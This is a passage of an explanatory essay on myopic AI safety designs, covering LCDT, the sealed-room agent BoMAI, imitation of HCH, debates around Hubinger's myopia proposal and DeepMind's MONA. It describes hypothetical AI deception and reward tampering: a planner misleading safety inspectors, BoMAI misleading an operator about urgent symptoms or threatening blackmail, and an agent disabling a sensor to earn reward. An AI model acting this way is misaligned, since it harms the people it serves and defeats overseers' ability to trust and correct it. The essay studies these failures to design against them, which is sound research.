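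*A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*, another of Schwarz's posts, describes a choice in which an agent gets less money than it could because it leaves its own later choice out of its predictions. Behind the left door is a box with 7 dollars. Behind the right door are a black box and a white box, and the agent must take one. A psychologist has predicted which one it would take and put 10 dollars in it. The agent doesn't know which it would take, so "go right and take the black box" seems worth 5 dollars, as does the same plan with the white box. An agent that chooses both acts now therefore goes left for 7 dollars. If it had gone right and taken whichever box it reached for, it would almost certainly have got 10.

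Schwarz suggests allowing a vaguer plan: to go right without settling which box to choose. But the agent can see that this plan is worth 10 dollars only if it expects its later choice to match the psychologist's forecast, so it must treat that choice as something to predict.

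## Choosing a whole plan in a single act

The reader who objected that LCDT removes multi-step planning conceded that it might still work for an agent with a very rich action space (the set of acts it can choose from at one decision). An agent that could decide how to do a whole task in one choice would have no later decisions, so there would be no influence on them for LCDT to remove.

### Sequences, contingent plans and programs

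The simplest way to choose a whole plan in a single act is to choose a fixed sequence of steps. An LCDT agent that has to turn five dials one at a time may leave the lock alone. If it can enter all five settings with one command, it compares the 100,000 possible combinations and enters the one that opens the lock. Opening the lock this way is worth 9.95 after subtracting the effort of five turns.

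A fixed sequence can't respond to anything the agent sees on the way, so it doesn't help with the prize behind one of two doors. For that, the agent needs to choose a contingent plan as a single act:

| Plan chosen as one act | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Open the left door, or open the right one | 5 |
| Look, then open the left door regardless, or the right one regardless | 4 |
| Look, then open the door with the prize | 9 |
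| Look, then open the other door | −1 |

With these options, LCDT picks the plan worth 9, as CDT does. When the agent chose one step at a time, it skipped looking and got 5 on average.

The number of such plans grows very quickly. With ten possible acts at each of ten steps, there are $10^{10}$ fixed sequences, or ten billion. If the agent gets a yes-or-no observation between steps, it could be in one situation at the first step, two at the second, four at the third, and so on up to 512 at the tenth, which makes 1,023 decision points. A contingent plan assigns one of ten acts to each of them, so there are $10^{1023}$ plans.

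Any one of these plans takes only 1,023 digits and would fit on a page. But a task of 20 steps has more than a million decision points, and one of 30 steps has more than a billion. For tasks of that length, the agent would have to choose a program or build a machine. A program can cover a billion situations with a few rules, such as "turn right whenever the way ahead is blocked", and keep running for as long as the task lasts.

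### Who carries out the plan

Even if the agent chooses the whole plan in one act, something still has to open a door after the look. If the agent's later self does it, and the causal graph labels that later self as an agent, opening the door is another decision. LCDT cuts the link from the plan to that decision, so the plan is again worth 1 less than not looking.

This is odd, because an LCDT agent that has seen the prize would open the right door for its own reasons, just as the plan says. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz calls a plan choosable if it would be a rational choice when the options are whole plans, and implementable if the agent could rationally choose each step when it comes. Under LCDT, "look, then open the door with the prize" is choosable but not implementable, because the agent could not rationally choose to look. Even a resolute later self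 would not help, because the agent ignores the effect of adopting the plan on what that self does.

If a machine without an agent label carries out the plan, an LCDT agent counts everything the machine does as an effect of its own choice. Suppose a doctor is unsure which of two drugs a patient needs, with the same payoffs as the two doors. The doctor can enter a standing order to test the patient's blood and then dispense whichever drug the result calls for. The doctor presses the same keys whether the order goes to a dispensing machine or a pharmacist, but an LCDT doctor values the order differently in each case. If it goes to the machine, it is worth 9. If it goes to the pharmacist, the doctor assumes that the pharmacist will choose the right drug with some fixed probability whatever the order says, and so sees the order as adding only the price of the test.

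Machinery that can carry out a whole plan lets the agent commit to that plan, even if no option is labelled a commitment. This restores much more than the agent's willingness to look behind doors. If the agent can write a program that builds and runs the whole paperclip factory, its choice no longer depends on what it expects its later self to do. It will also pay for a survey of the ground, since the program will use the result.

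The agent still sees no benefit in influencing people, because LCDT cuts the last link of every path into a labelled decision, including paths that run through machines. It sees no advantage in a program that emails builders to ask for foundations, but a large advantage in one that pours the foundations with its own equipment. So the agent would favour projects that don't need people's cooperation. That makes it less likely to deceive anyone on purpose, but a large automated project of this kind is not obviously safe.

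The program could itself be a planner. If the graph labels the planner as an agent, writing its code seems pointless, because LCDT treats the planner's choices as fixed. If the graph doesn't, the LCDT agent has as much reason to write it as a CDT agent would, except that it doesn't count whatever the planner might achieve by influencing people. Suppose a simple script would run the factory well enough to be worth 8, and a general-purpose planner would be worth 9 because it copes better with breakdowns. The agent builds the planner. Once running, the planner may find that misleading the safety inspectors raises output. The LCDT agent did not build it for that purpose, but had no reason to prevent the deception either.

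This brings back the kind of self-modification that LCDT was meant to rule out. Designers who want the agent to plan through machines but not through successors must decide which machines count as agents.

### What counts as an agent

The standing order is easy to classify when a simple machine reads it. If the hospital adds a language model that checks each order against the patient's records and may refuse to dispense, it is no longer clear whether the order goes to an agent, even though the doctor presses the same keys. The same question arises when a coding agent saves instructions for its next session. The next session runs the same model, so it seems as much an agent as the first, but someone could also describe it as a program that takes a file as input.

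An LCDT agent has to settle such cases before it can evaluate anything. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* suggests some ways to find the agents. The concept of an agent may be so natural that a good world model labels agents without special effort. Shimi and Hubinger think large language models might do this, since they learn to reproduce many texts that rely on the concept. They also hope that finite factored sets, a mathematical framework for inferring which variables influence which, will help. Finally, they suggest training the system to imitate how people explain behaviour by beliefs and goals, which philosophers call the intentional stance. People tend to see agents in too many places, so such a system would err on the side of caution.

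However, cautiously labelling more things as agents leaves an LCDT agent with fewer machines through which it can carry out a plan. People say that a thermostat wants to keep the room warm and that a chess program is trying to trap the queen. An LCDT agent that labelled both as agents would see no point in setting the thermostat. A narrower label leaves more machines available, but it may miss some people.

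A system that learns its own world model may not represent people as separate things. Holtman pointed out in the discussion of LCDT that a single variable may stand for a large part of the surroundings, including vases, conveyor belts and the people near them. If the variable counts as a decision, the agent can't plan to move a vase, but if it doesn't, the agent is free to manipulate the people. Designers could try to split the variable into a human part and the rest. Holtman thought that even imperfect labels would suppress some kinds of manipulation, which seems right, although a capable agent would tend to find whatever the labels missed.

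The opposite problem arises when the model is too detailed. A commenter imagined an LCDT agent reasoning that it could never influence an agent, but had found inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets" that produced results it wanted. It might also conclude that it could not influence its future self but could change a few logic gates in a processor. Shimi agreed that this was a real difficulty. An LCDT agent needs to know when it has split an agent into parts, and still treat the whole as something it can't influence.

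Shimi also expected that a competitive LCDT agent would have to model a person in more detail than a single probability distribution over that person's actions. So the models that predict people best are also the ones in which the agent label is easiest to lose. Training that rewards results could make this worse by favouring models that describe people as mechanisms, since these give the agent more ways to get results.

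Collman argued that whether something is labelled an agent should depend on how it behaves. If a simulation gives the same output as a person for every input, it seems to be an agent whenever the person is, even if no single part of it looks like one. This rule would prevent the planning agent from avoiding the label by redescribing people. But the label would also apply to any machine that could carry out a complicated plan as flexibly as a person, and a rich action space is most useful when the planning agent has such machines.

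### Searching for the plan

An agent that has a suitable machine still has to find a good plan to give it. Expected utility theory usually assumes that an agent can compare all its acts without using any time or effort. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would finish the ten billion fixed sequences in ten seconds, but it could never finish the $10^{1023}$ contingent plans.

Backward induction is far more efficient. In the ten-step task, there are about 539 billion possible histories of acts and observations that end just before one of the ten choices. The agent compares ten acts for each history, making about 5.4 trillion comparisons, which would take the same computer an hour and a half. The method works by splitting the single act back into the separate choices that the act was supposed to replace.

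LCDT may then apply to those choices too, as it may to any step of the agent's reasoning. Suppose the agent can spend 0.1 in effort to find out which of two groups of plans is worth studying more closely. If the next stage of the search is a labelled decision, the agent sees only the loss of 0.1, so it would settle for a plan it could find without deliberate effort.

Treating the search as ordinary computation avoids this, and it seems fairly harmless if the search only looks for the plan with the highest LCDT value. Such a search returns the plan an exhaustive comparison would find, or a slightly worse one, and gives plans no credit for influencing people. But a search that can handle very large action spaces would probably have to be learned, and a learned search might optimize for something other than LCDT value.

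Hubinger discussed a similar problem in the discussion of *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. Collman had pointed out that an LCDT agent might run computations that count as agents. It would then misjudge the effects of adjusting those computations, because it would ignore any effects that came through those agents. Hubinger called this a real concern. He thought the agent has to understand how to split its own decision node into individual computations, so that it can work efficiently, and know which of them to label as agents. He added that every decision theory based on CDT has trouble splitting nodes like this, and he hoped that finite factored sets would help.

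The problem is more serious for LCDT than for ordinary CDT. If an LCDT agent mistakes one of its later computations for a decision, it ignores its influence on that computation. A CDT agent that makes the same mistake still counts this influence, so the value it assigns to a plan hardly changes.

A rich action space therefore makes multi-step planning possible, but only if the label applies to neither the search for the plan nor the machinery that carries it out. The agent then plans much as a CDT agent does, except where people are involved.

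### A planner in a sealed room

Designers can also limit an agent's influence physically, without changing how it plans. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent of this kind called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step brings a reward of 0.

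BoMAI cares only about its total reward in the current episode. At the start of each episode $i$, it picks the world model $\hat\nu$ that it considers most probable, and then a policy for all $m$ steps of the episode:

$$\pi_i^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\hat\nu}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)}\right],$$

where $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at step $j$. So BoMAI really does choose a whole contingent plan at once. It also counts its influence on its own later acts and on the operator, as far as these affect the episode's reward. If the two doors were in the room, it would pay to look.

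BoMAI would not give up any reward to find out which world model is true, though, because it plans the rest of the episode as if the model it considers most probable were certain. Cohen and colleagues compensate by having a human mentor take over for entire episodes. The probability that the mentor takes over is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from the episode, capped at 1. Since BoMAI has only a finite amount to learn, the mentor takes over less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least about as much reward per episode as the mentor would, provided that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities it considers.

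BoMAI is argued to be safe because no information leaves the room while the door is closed, so it can affect the outside world only after the episode is over and the operator has given all the rewards. Taking over the world would then not increase its reward. In causal incentive terms, BoMAI has no control incentive on the outside world. LCDT achieves a similar result by having the agent plan with a model that omits some of its real influence, whereas BoMAI can plan with an accurate model because the room removes that influence.

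BoMAI still has to learn that the outside world can't affect its reward. It might instead come to believe that its reward depends on the number stored in the computer's memory, and that an operator could be tricked into starting a process that changes this number after the operator leaves. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits the evidence as well as the truth does. Cohen and colleagues therefore give a world model a lower prior probability the more memory it uses during an episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which the outside world affects the reward needs more memory than the true one. Under this assumption, they prove that a severe enough penalty brings the probability that BoMAI will eventually plan only with harmless models as close to 1 as they wish.

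There is little evidence for the assumption. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, compare ten simulated environments, mostly simple control tasks, and find that successful agents tend to use wider neural networks in larger environments. But the networks for two walking tasks with equally large state spaces had 400 and 1,600 units, so the difficulty of the task clearly matters too. Cohen and colleagues present the comparison as preliminary. They found no data on whether adding an outside world to the *same* environment requires more memory, which is what they need to know.

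Their proof also gives no definite guarantee about BoMAI's early episodes. They expect BoMAI to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. This is plausible, since the mentor could demonstrate it repeatedly.

### What the sealed room allows

Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times. Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers might borrow features of its design if they find a practical way to build general intelligence. Even a practical version would be useful only for tasks that an operator or an automatic test can score before the door opens. An operator could ask it for an argument, a proof or a research proposal, but couldn't use it to run a factory.

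It also has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. In a prize-winning comment on the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguished answers that look good to a human from answers that are good. Cohen and colleagues reply that people can learn from the agent's failures because they aren't catastrophic. If a proposal is wrong, the operators return knowing more, ask for a new proposal, and in the next episode ask for the best argument against that new proposal.

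A commenter noticed that the door sometimes gives BoMAI a reason to mislead the operator. Suppose an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the episode has ten steps, each with a reward of up to 1, an honest "yes" on the first step might earn 1 before the operator leaves, while a reassuring "no" could keep the operator there for all ten steps and earn 10.

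Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause harm in the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward, and since it doesn't care what happens there, it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This works if the operator recognises the danger, but it is less reassuring if the operator leaves with a harmful idea they believe is good. BoMAI would have no reason to avoid that outcome, even though it wouldn't be aiming for it.

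The 2021 paper adds two variants meant to produce correct answers. In one, two agents in the room argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens early. The hope is that a false argument is hard to sustain against a clever opponent.

The other variant rewards the agent for improving the operator's forecasts. At the end of an episode, the operator states a probability $c$ that some event will happen. The agent's score will be $\log c$ if the event happens and $\log(1-c)$ if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. If the agent gives the event a 90 per cent chance, its expected score is about −0.69 when the operator says 50 per cent and −0.33 when the operator says 90 per cent. The agent therefore does best by persuading the operator to adopt its own estimate, though it could use bad arguments to do so.

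This variant has to predict which events will happen. Cohen and colleagues make it treat those predictions as independent of its own acts, so it has no incentive to rig the outcomes. LCDT treats other agents' decisions in a similar way, but this variant only requires designers to identify the record of outcomes, which is much easier than labelling every agent in the world.

The basic version of BoMAI and the two ways of using LCDT differ in which plans they allow:

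| | LCDT, one step at a time | LCDT, choosing a program for unlabelled machinery | BoMAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays to look before choosing a door | No | Yes | Yes, within an episode |
| Has a reason to influence people | No | No | Yes, the operator during the episode |
| Has a reason to start a year-long project outside | Sometimes | Yes | No |

BoMAI is myopic but still plans, because its designers limited which rewards it maximises and what it can affect while earning them, and did not limit its influence on its own later choices. Its plans end with the episode. In a ten-year research programme, BoMAI can propose the next experiment, but people have to carry it out, judge the result and decide what to ask next.

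## Imitating a system that plans

Shimi and Hubinger wanted to use LCDT agents as simulators, mainly of HCH. The agent's only goal is to output what HCH would output next, and HCH does plan. This goal doesn't depend on the later effects of the agent's acts, so the agent may not need most of what LCDT removes.

### A human who can consult copies of himself

Paul Christiano defined HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", in a post of that name (2018). In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he could use the machine himself. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on.

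If Hugh passed on every question unchanged, nobody would do any work. A commenter described a better strategy. When asked to prove a theorem, Hugh decides he could do it with three smaller results, and asks the machine for each. The copy who receives the first may split it again, until some copy gets a question small enough to answer alone. The copies then pass their answers back up to Hugh.

Christiano considered HCH the best precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment". When someone asked what HCH could achieve with ten levels, and a day of thinking and ten questions per copy, he guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity. That would take about 1.1 billion copies and three million years of human work. The questioner doubted this because each copy has only a day, which isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus.

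The definition can also fit more than one system. If the chain of questions never ends, an answer that brainwashes every reader into repeating it would satisfy the definition too. Christiano agreed that somebody would have to rule out such solutions, and he wouldn't trust a method to find the right one by luck.

### One decision by the imitator

Suppose an LCDT agent gets a utility of 1 if its output matches HCH's and 0 otherwise. Someone describes the two doors to it, with a prize worth 10 behind one of them and a price of 1 for looking, and asks what to do. The agent decides in three steps:

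1. It predicts HCH's answer. It gives "look first" a probability of 0.9, and "open the left door" and "open the right door" 0.05 each.
2. It compares each output it could give with these possible answers. "Look first" has an expected utility of 0.9, and the others have 0.05.
3. It outputs "look first".

As in the simple imitation problem, LCDT has no link to cut. An LCDT agent that wanted the prize itself would never pay to look, but the imitator recommends looking because HCH would. If the prize turns out to be on the left, the next question includes that fact, and the imitator says "open the left door", again because HCH would. The imitator has then guided someone through a contingent plan, while valuing each output only for matching HCH's.

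This also answers Collman's worry that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free up disk space. Hubinger pointed out in the discussion of *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* that HCH wouldn't do that, so the imitator wouldn't either. The gap between the imitator's next output and HCH's is the only part of its utility that it can affect without going through another agent.

Designers still have to define that gap carefully. Suppose HCH would recommend 10 milligrams of a drug with probability 0.6 and 20 milligrams with probability 0.4. An agent that maximises its chance of matching HCH exactly would recommend 10 milligrams, but one that minimises the expected squared difference would recommend 14, a dose HCH would never recommend.

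### The imitator's goal and the planner's goals

A commenter asked how such an agent could be myopic, since it has to think about long-term consequences whenever HCH would. Shimi replied that the agent thinks about them only to predict what HCH would do. Similarly, someone who bets on a grandmaster's next move may have to study the endgame even if they don't care who wins.

An agent with this goal never chooses an output because it will make later outputs easier to predict. Xu and Hubinger had noted the same advantage of a myopic imitator in *Open Problems with Myopia*, but warned that any imperfect imitation would be unsafe. Even an accurate imitator would deceive people if HCH would. Shimi was less convinced than Hubinger that HCH would be honest, but thought that even an imitator of a deceptive system would have no reason to hide how its simulation works, which could help researchers inspect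 it.

One critic saw no significant difference between a system that learns to maximise long-run reward and one that myopically imitates such a learner. Hubinger agreed that the two training set-ups could be the same, but said the resulting systems might still work differently inside. The difference would matter if a system could make the next question easier by answering the current one badly. A system with long-term goals might do that, but a true imitator wouldn't unless the system it imitates would.

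The imitator can't give better advice than HCH except by accident. Christiano wrote that a practical version of HCH built from a prediction algorithm cannot be more capable than that algorithm, and he suspected it would be less capable. He also thought that the more guarded Hugh is about what he reads and believes, the less the whole system can do, but the more likely it is to reflect Hugh's interests.

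Developers can't avoid the problem by running HCH directly, because it is far too large. They can't simply collect examples of its answers either. Shimi thought simulation was more powerful than ordinary imitation learning because a simulator can model an ideal process that nobody has ever observed.

### Simulating people without creating agents

Collman points out that an LCDT agent misjudges any of its own computations that count as agents. This problem is especially serious for simulating HCH, because an accurate simulation of people would contain agents.

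Suppose the agent's simulation includes a simulated Hugh, and the agent can give him better notes for an effort of 0.01. The notes would raise the chance of a correct prediction from 0.6 to 0.9. But the agent ignores this improvement because it comes through the simulated Hugh's decisions, so it doesn't give him the notes. The agent could also save 0.01 of effort by erasing half his memory. It does this even though the chance of a correct prediction would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, because it counts only the effort saved.

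Hubinger replied that wanting to match an agent's output is different from running an agent. An LCDT agent would try to predict HCH without using any agents. For example, if Hugh's answer to a question is the product of 37 and 48, a calculator can predict it without simulating Hugh. Hubinger thought this might be safer than creating agents inside the system, but granted that it might be impossible to do efficiently.

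His reply works well for arithmetic. It is much less convincing for questions such as how to settle a dispute between two colleagues, where a good prediction may require something that weighs reasons as Hugh does. Collman judged agents by their behaviour, so he would count anything that gives a person's answers to every question as an agent. But he allowed that a simulator might need to reproduce only some of those answers, and that a partial copy might not count as an agent.

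Collman also pointed out that an agent could create other agents without aiming to. For example, an adjustment that usually makes a predictive program more accurate might occasionally turn it into an agent, and the LCDT agent would then reason badly about that program. A few months later, Collman still thought that LCDT removed the incentives it was meant to remove, but he expected it to be too broken to do anything useful.

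### Learning a model of HCH

A later post about LCDT raised the question of where the agent's model of HCH comes from. If developers supply a finished model, the agent only has to copy the model's output. LCDT then contributes almost nothing, and the safety of the system depends on whatever produced the model.

The other possibility is that the agent learns the model itself. But an LCDT agent has no more reason to work to learn than to pay to look behind a door. It wouldn't ask Hugh a single question, even if his answer would make all its later predictions more accurate.

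Since LCDT governs only the agent's choices, a training process can improve the model without the agent deciding to learn, much as a small child learns language without planning to. But LCDT's protection against deception doesn't cover that process, which may be far more powerful than the choice of an output. Training might produce an inaccurate causal graph whose errors happen to cancel the effects of LCDT's cuts. An agent using that graph would score well and could still influence people.

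Shimi and Hubinger had hoped that an LCDT agent's model of HCH would at least be easier to understand than an ordinary trained network. Collman saw no reason to expect this, because the agent only needs to run its model. The causal graph could contain a single opaque function that takes in a question and returns HCH's answer. Shimi thought that a competitive agent would have a detailed graph, from which researchers could tell which part represented the human. But if the agent predicts the human mostly by using a general model of human beings, as Collman thought plausible, that model could be as hard to read as any other network.

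### Can a powerful objective be myopic?

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (November 2021), Hubinger proposed a plan for making AI safe within current machine learning. Developers would find a natural class of agents that never deceive, build tools to recognise them, and keep a model inside that class throughout training. His best guess for the class was myopic agents, which care only about their next action. He thought such an agent could even be a good chief executive by imitating a process that plans.

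Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, compared this to the fable in which the mice agree to put a bell on the cat, a plan that depends on a step nobody knows how to carry out. An AI that could make a decisive difference would have to do something like design a system of molecular machines that works as intended for days. Yudkowsky argued that such work is far-sighted whatever the parts of the AI look like, just as a computer isn't short-sighted merely because its transistors have no model of the future.

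A commenter, TekhneMakre, summarised this as a kind of conservation law: if an AI's plans bring about particular distant consequences, something in the AI must have reasoned about those consequences. Yudkowsky endorsed the summary. Another commenter, TurnTrout, explained why using the example of a trip to a shop. If either of two roads may be closed, a plan that always gets the traveller there must depend on which one is closed. A complicated plan faces many such obstacles, so a process that reliably completes it must be able to take them into account.

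Hubinger agreed, but said that this had nothing to do with myopia in his sense. His agent would reason about distant consequences as much as the task required, but only to find the right next output. He asked why an agent that only wanted to imitate him would deceive anyone if he never did so himself.

Imitation is a good answer to the claim that a myopic agent can't solve far-sighted problems. The bettor who predicts a grandmaster shows that an agent can reason about a goal without having it. But the answer assumes that developers have something safe and powerful to imitate. The commenter dxu argued that an imitation too weak to reproduce a planner's deceptive strategies is probably too weak to reproduce its useful ones, since both come from the same reasoning about how to reach a goal, and that an imitation strong enough for both is no safer than the planner. Hubinger replied that nobody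 should imitate a deceptive planner. He wanted to use imitation to make a safe but impossibly slow process usable, with myopia keeping the copying from introducing deception.

He conceded, however, that HCH probably isn't capable enough, and proposed more powerful objectives that still concern only one output. For example, the agent could score each hypothesis by multiplying how plausible HCH finds it in advance by how probable it makes the data, then output the one with the highest score. A hypothesis with a prior of 0.2 that gives the data a probability of 0.5 scores 0.1, so it beats one with a prior of 0.6 that gives the data a probability of 0.1, which scores 0.06. The agent could therefore find explanations that HCH would never have thought of. This improves on copying HCH's answers, but someone still has to turn the hypotheses into plans.

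Edouard Harris, another commenter, restated the proposal using a hypothetical trustworthy man called Bob. If developers could copy Bob's brain into software and run it a million times faster, he could do a million years of thinking in one year. Harris understood Hubinger to be suggesting that developers train a model to imitate Bob instead, and thought the hard part would be finding a Bob everyone trusted. Yudkowsky was more worried about the copying. He expected that accurate copies would arrive years too late, and that imperfect copies doing vast amounts of work would be lethal.

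Even random errors can badly damage a structure like HCH. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake, and any mistake spoils the final answer. If each copy above the bottom level passes ten questions to other copies, a tree of two levels gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and one of three levels 33 per cent. With four levels, which take 1,111 copies, the chance is about 1 in 70,000. Copies could check each other's work, but copies of the same flawed model will often make the same mistake. Holtman had raised this worry about LCDT's use of HCH. Collman thought the system might cope if its model of people recorded its own uncertainty, so that uncertainty would accumulate rather than hidden errors.

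Hubinger agreed with Yudkowsky that a straightforward imitation of Bob may have a quite different goal that happens to produce similar behaviour. He wouldn't consider such a model safe to train, let alone to run in large numbers. He wanted a model that was actually trying to match what a whole team of Bobs would say. That makes his proposal more coherent than its critics acknowledged, but it also moves much of the difficulty to training such a model.

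### Would training find an imitator?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked why it should be easier to make a system want to imitate HCH than to make it want to do what people want. A system that imitates HCH has to plan for the long term anyway, so it might most naturally learn to share HCH's long-term goals. Hubinger accepted that training on imitation alone would probably produce a model with the wrong goal. His plan therefore relies on tools for inspecting the model, starting before it can deceive. He guessed that building these tools would be the hardest part.

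He did think myopia was relatively simple to ask for. LCDT defines myopia in terms of agents, so it need not be much more complicated than the concept of an agent. TekhneMakre disagreed. To imitate a person well, a system must organise its own thinking and reason about distant consequences, and TekhneMakre thought it very unnatural for a system to do all that without acquiring further aims.

An analysis done in 2022 under Hubinger's mentorship tried to compare myopic imitators with deceptive systems by the length of the program each would need. It treats a trained network as a program and assumes that training picks at random among the programs that fit the data perfectly, with each additional bit of length roughly halving a program's probability. A program 20 bits longer is therefore about a million times less likely.

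The imitator has an advantage here because a network that has learned to predict human writing already contains some procedure for predicting what people say. The imitator only has to call that procedure with the right person and the right question. Frequently used procedures also get short names. One that accounts for 1 in 1,024 of the program's references takes about 10 bits to name, and a procedure referenced half as often takes about 11.

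The imitator has to fit the training data perfectly, so it must memorise every case that its model of the human gets wrong, and this makes its program longer. If the program starts 30 bits shorter than a deceptive rival's but needs 50 bits of corrections, it ends up 20 bits longer, and the rival is about a million times more likely.

Under these assumptions, the myopic imitators usually did better than the other systems. But one of the two best just predicts its training data, and it generalises very badly in some cases. The other predicts the human and seems better behaved, but it sometimes does worse than its rivals because it can't game the training score in a way that they can.

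The analysis also suggests that describing an algorithm online could make it more likely to appear in a model. An algorithm that takes 60 bits to write out might take only 40 bits to refer to once it is among the trillion best-known things in the training data. The analysis therefore describes the deceptive algorithms in a separate document that web crawlers would have trouble finding.

The analysis explicitly excludes current networks, which don't seem to store compact programs of this kind. It is also limited to agents that ignore everything after the present step, and it leaves open whether LCDT is myopic in this sense. So it gives some reason to think that a myopic imitator isn't hopelessly complicated, but little reason to expect real training to produce one.

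### How developers train agents for long tasks

Language models begin as imitators, because the first and largest stage of their training is predicting text. Developers then turn them into agents, often by combining further imitation with reinforcement learning. *Navalia* (2026) describes a typical recipe. A strong teacher model completes research tasks on collections of documents, and a student model learns to reproduce the teacher's responses, except those the researchers judge poor. The researchers then train the student with reinforcement learning.

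*T1* (2026) reports the gain from each training stage for an agent that works through a computer's command line. Imitating demonstrations raised its score on a standard test by 5.6 percentage points, and reinforcement learning added another 14.6. The agent ranked second from last among the systems compared after imitation alone, and rose to fourth, above Claude Opus 4.6, after reinforcement learning.

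Developers who stopped at imitation would have missed almost three quarters of the improvement. But these figures don't show the most that imitation could achieve, because better demonstrations might have produced more of the improvement. The model had also learned a great deal by predicting text before either stage began.

Reinforcement learning can work on long tasks even if the reward depends only on the final outcome. The main experiment in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) used 259,200 attempts at tasks that took the agent an average of 42.5 turns. *MLExpert* (2026) cites several other systems that learn from outcomes, including one that uses the result of a whole attempt to train the decisions along the way. Training this way directly rewards early steps that help later, which a myopic design is supposed to avoid.

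Imitation remains attractive because it needs little computation. According to *PivotRL* (2026), however, it often makes a model worse at tasks outside its training, whereas full reinforcement learning preserves those abilities but needs far more computation. The paper's method starts from recorded demonstrations and adds a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation than the full version. Compared with imitation of the same data, it raised accuracy by about 4 per cent on agent tasks and 10 per cent on other tasks. NVIDIA used it to train its Nemotron-3-Super model.

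There is also a theoretical reason to worry about imitation on long tasks. In some continuous control problems, such as those in robotics, a smooth and deterministic imitator must make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Imitators that use randomness or remember earlier steps can avoid this growth. Language models usually do both, so the theorem doesn't rule out that they can imitate well.

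These papers describe open or smaller models, so they don't show the exact mixture that the leading companies use for their best systems, but they suggest that a pure imitator would struggle to compete as an agent. That matters for Hubinger's plan, which requires the leading company to adopt his method and others to copy it. In 2021, the commenter Quintin Pope objected that companies adopt whatever gives the best results, and doubted that the safest approach would also be the most capable.

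Current practice also differs from the proposal in what the student imitates. Shimi and Hubinger wanted an agent to imitate careful people who consult each other. In recipes like *Navalia*'s, the student imitates another AI model, which may have learned to plan from rewards for completing long tasks. If that model has learned to earn reward in ways its developers would reject, the student can learn them too.

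## Training on one step with an overseer's foresight

Reinforcement learning on outcomes can teach an agent early steps that its developers would reject if they understood them. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in January 2025, describes a way to use reinforcement learning without letting later rewards reinforce earlier steps. The method rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later.

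MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps together to earn a high reward. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then do something the sensor would have caught. In a single-step hack, one bad act earns the reward by itself, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. The DeepMind researchers think multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect, because early steps can spoil the evaluation of later ones and because a long series of acts can lead to a situation nobody understands. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, but MONA is meant to help even when nobody would notice the hack.

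### The overseer looks ahead

At step $i$, ordinary training favours the act $a_i$ with the highest expected total of present and later rewards. MONA favours the act with the highest sum of just two numbers:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Ordinary training:}\quad &\max_{a_i}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots+\gamma^{T-i}r_T\right]\\ \text{MONA:}\quad &\max_{a_i}\ \left(r^I_i+r^A_i\right)\end{aligned}$$

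Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $T$ is the last step, $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the act improves the agent's prospects.

In the case of the prize worth 10 behind one of two doors, an agent rewarded only for the present step would guess, because looking brings it −1 now. Under MONA, an overseer who expects the agent to open the right door after looking gives looking an approval of 10. Looking then scores 10 − 1 = 9, against 5 for guessing, so the agent looks. Looking still scores higher if the overseer is less sure, as long as she thinks the agent is more than 60 per cent likely to find the prize afterwards.

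The overseer now predicts the agent's later choice, the term $P(a_2\mid \mathrm{do}(a_1))$ in CDT's two-step formula. The agent can therefore take good first steps without valuing their effect on its later self. LCDT couldn't work this way with a human overseer, because an LCDT agent is indifferent to a person's approval.

*MONA* proves two results about the method's performance. If approval equals the future reward that a perfect planner would collect after each act, MONA produces an optimal policy. If approval equals the future reward that some expert would collect, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and sometimes better. Suppose a hiker habitually takes the river path, for a walk worth 5 to her, although she knows that starting up the hill would lead to a walk worth 8. An imitator would take the river path, but an agent trained on her estimates would go up the hill. Both proofs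 are about measured reward, so they don't help if the measure is wrong.

### What the agent has a reason to control

The act $a_i$ leads to the state $s_i$. By Theorem 3.1, an ordinary agent choosing $a_i$ has an instrumental control incentive on every state and reward from then on, $s_i,\dots,s_T$ and $r_i,\dots,r_T$. A MONA agent has one on $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, but not on any later state or reward.

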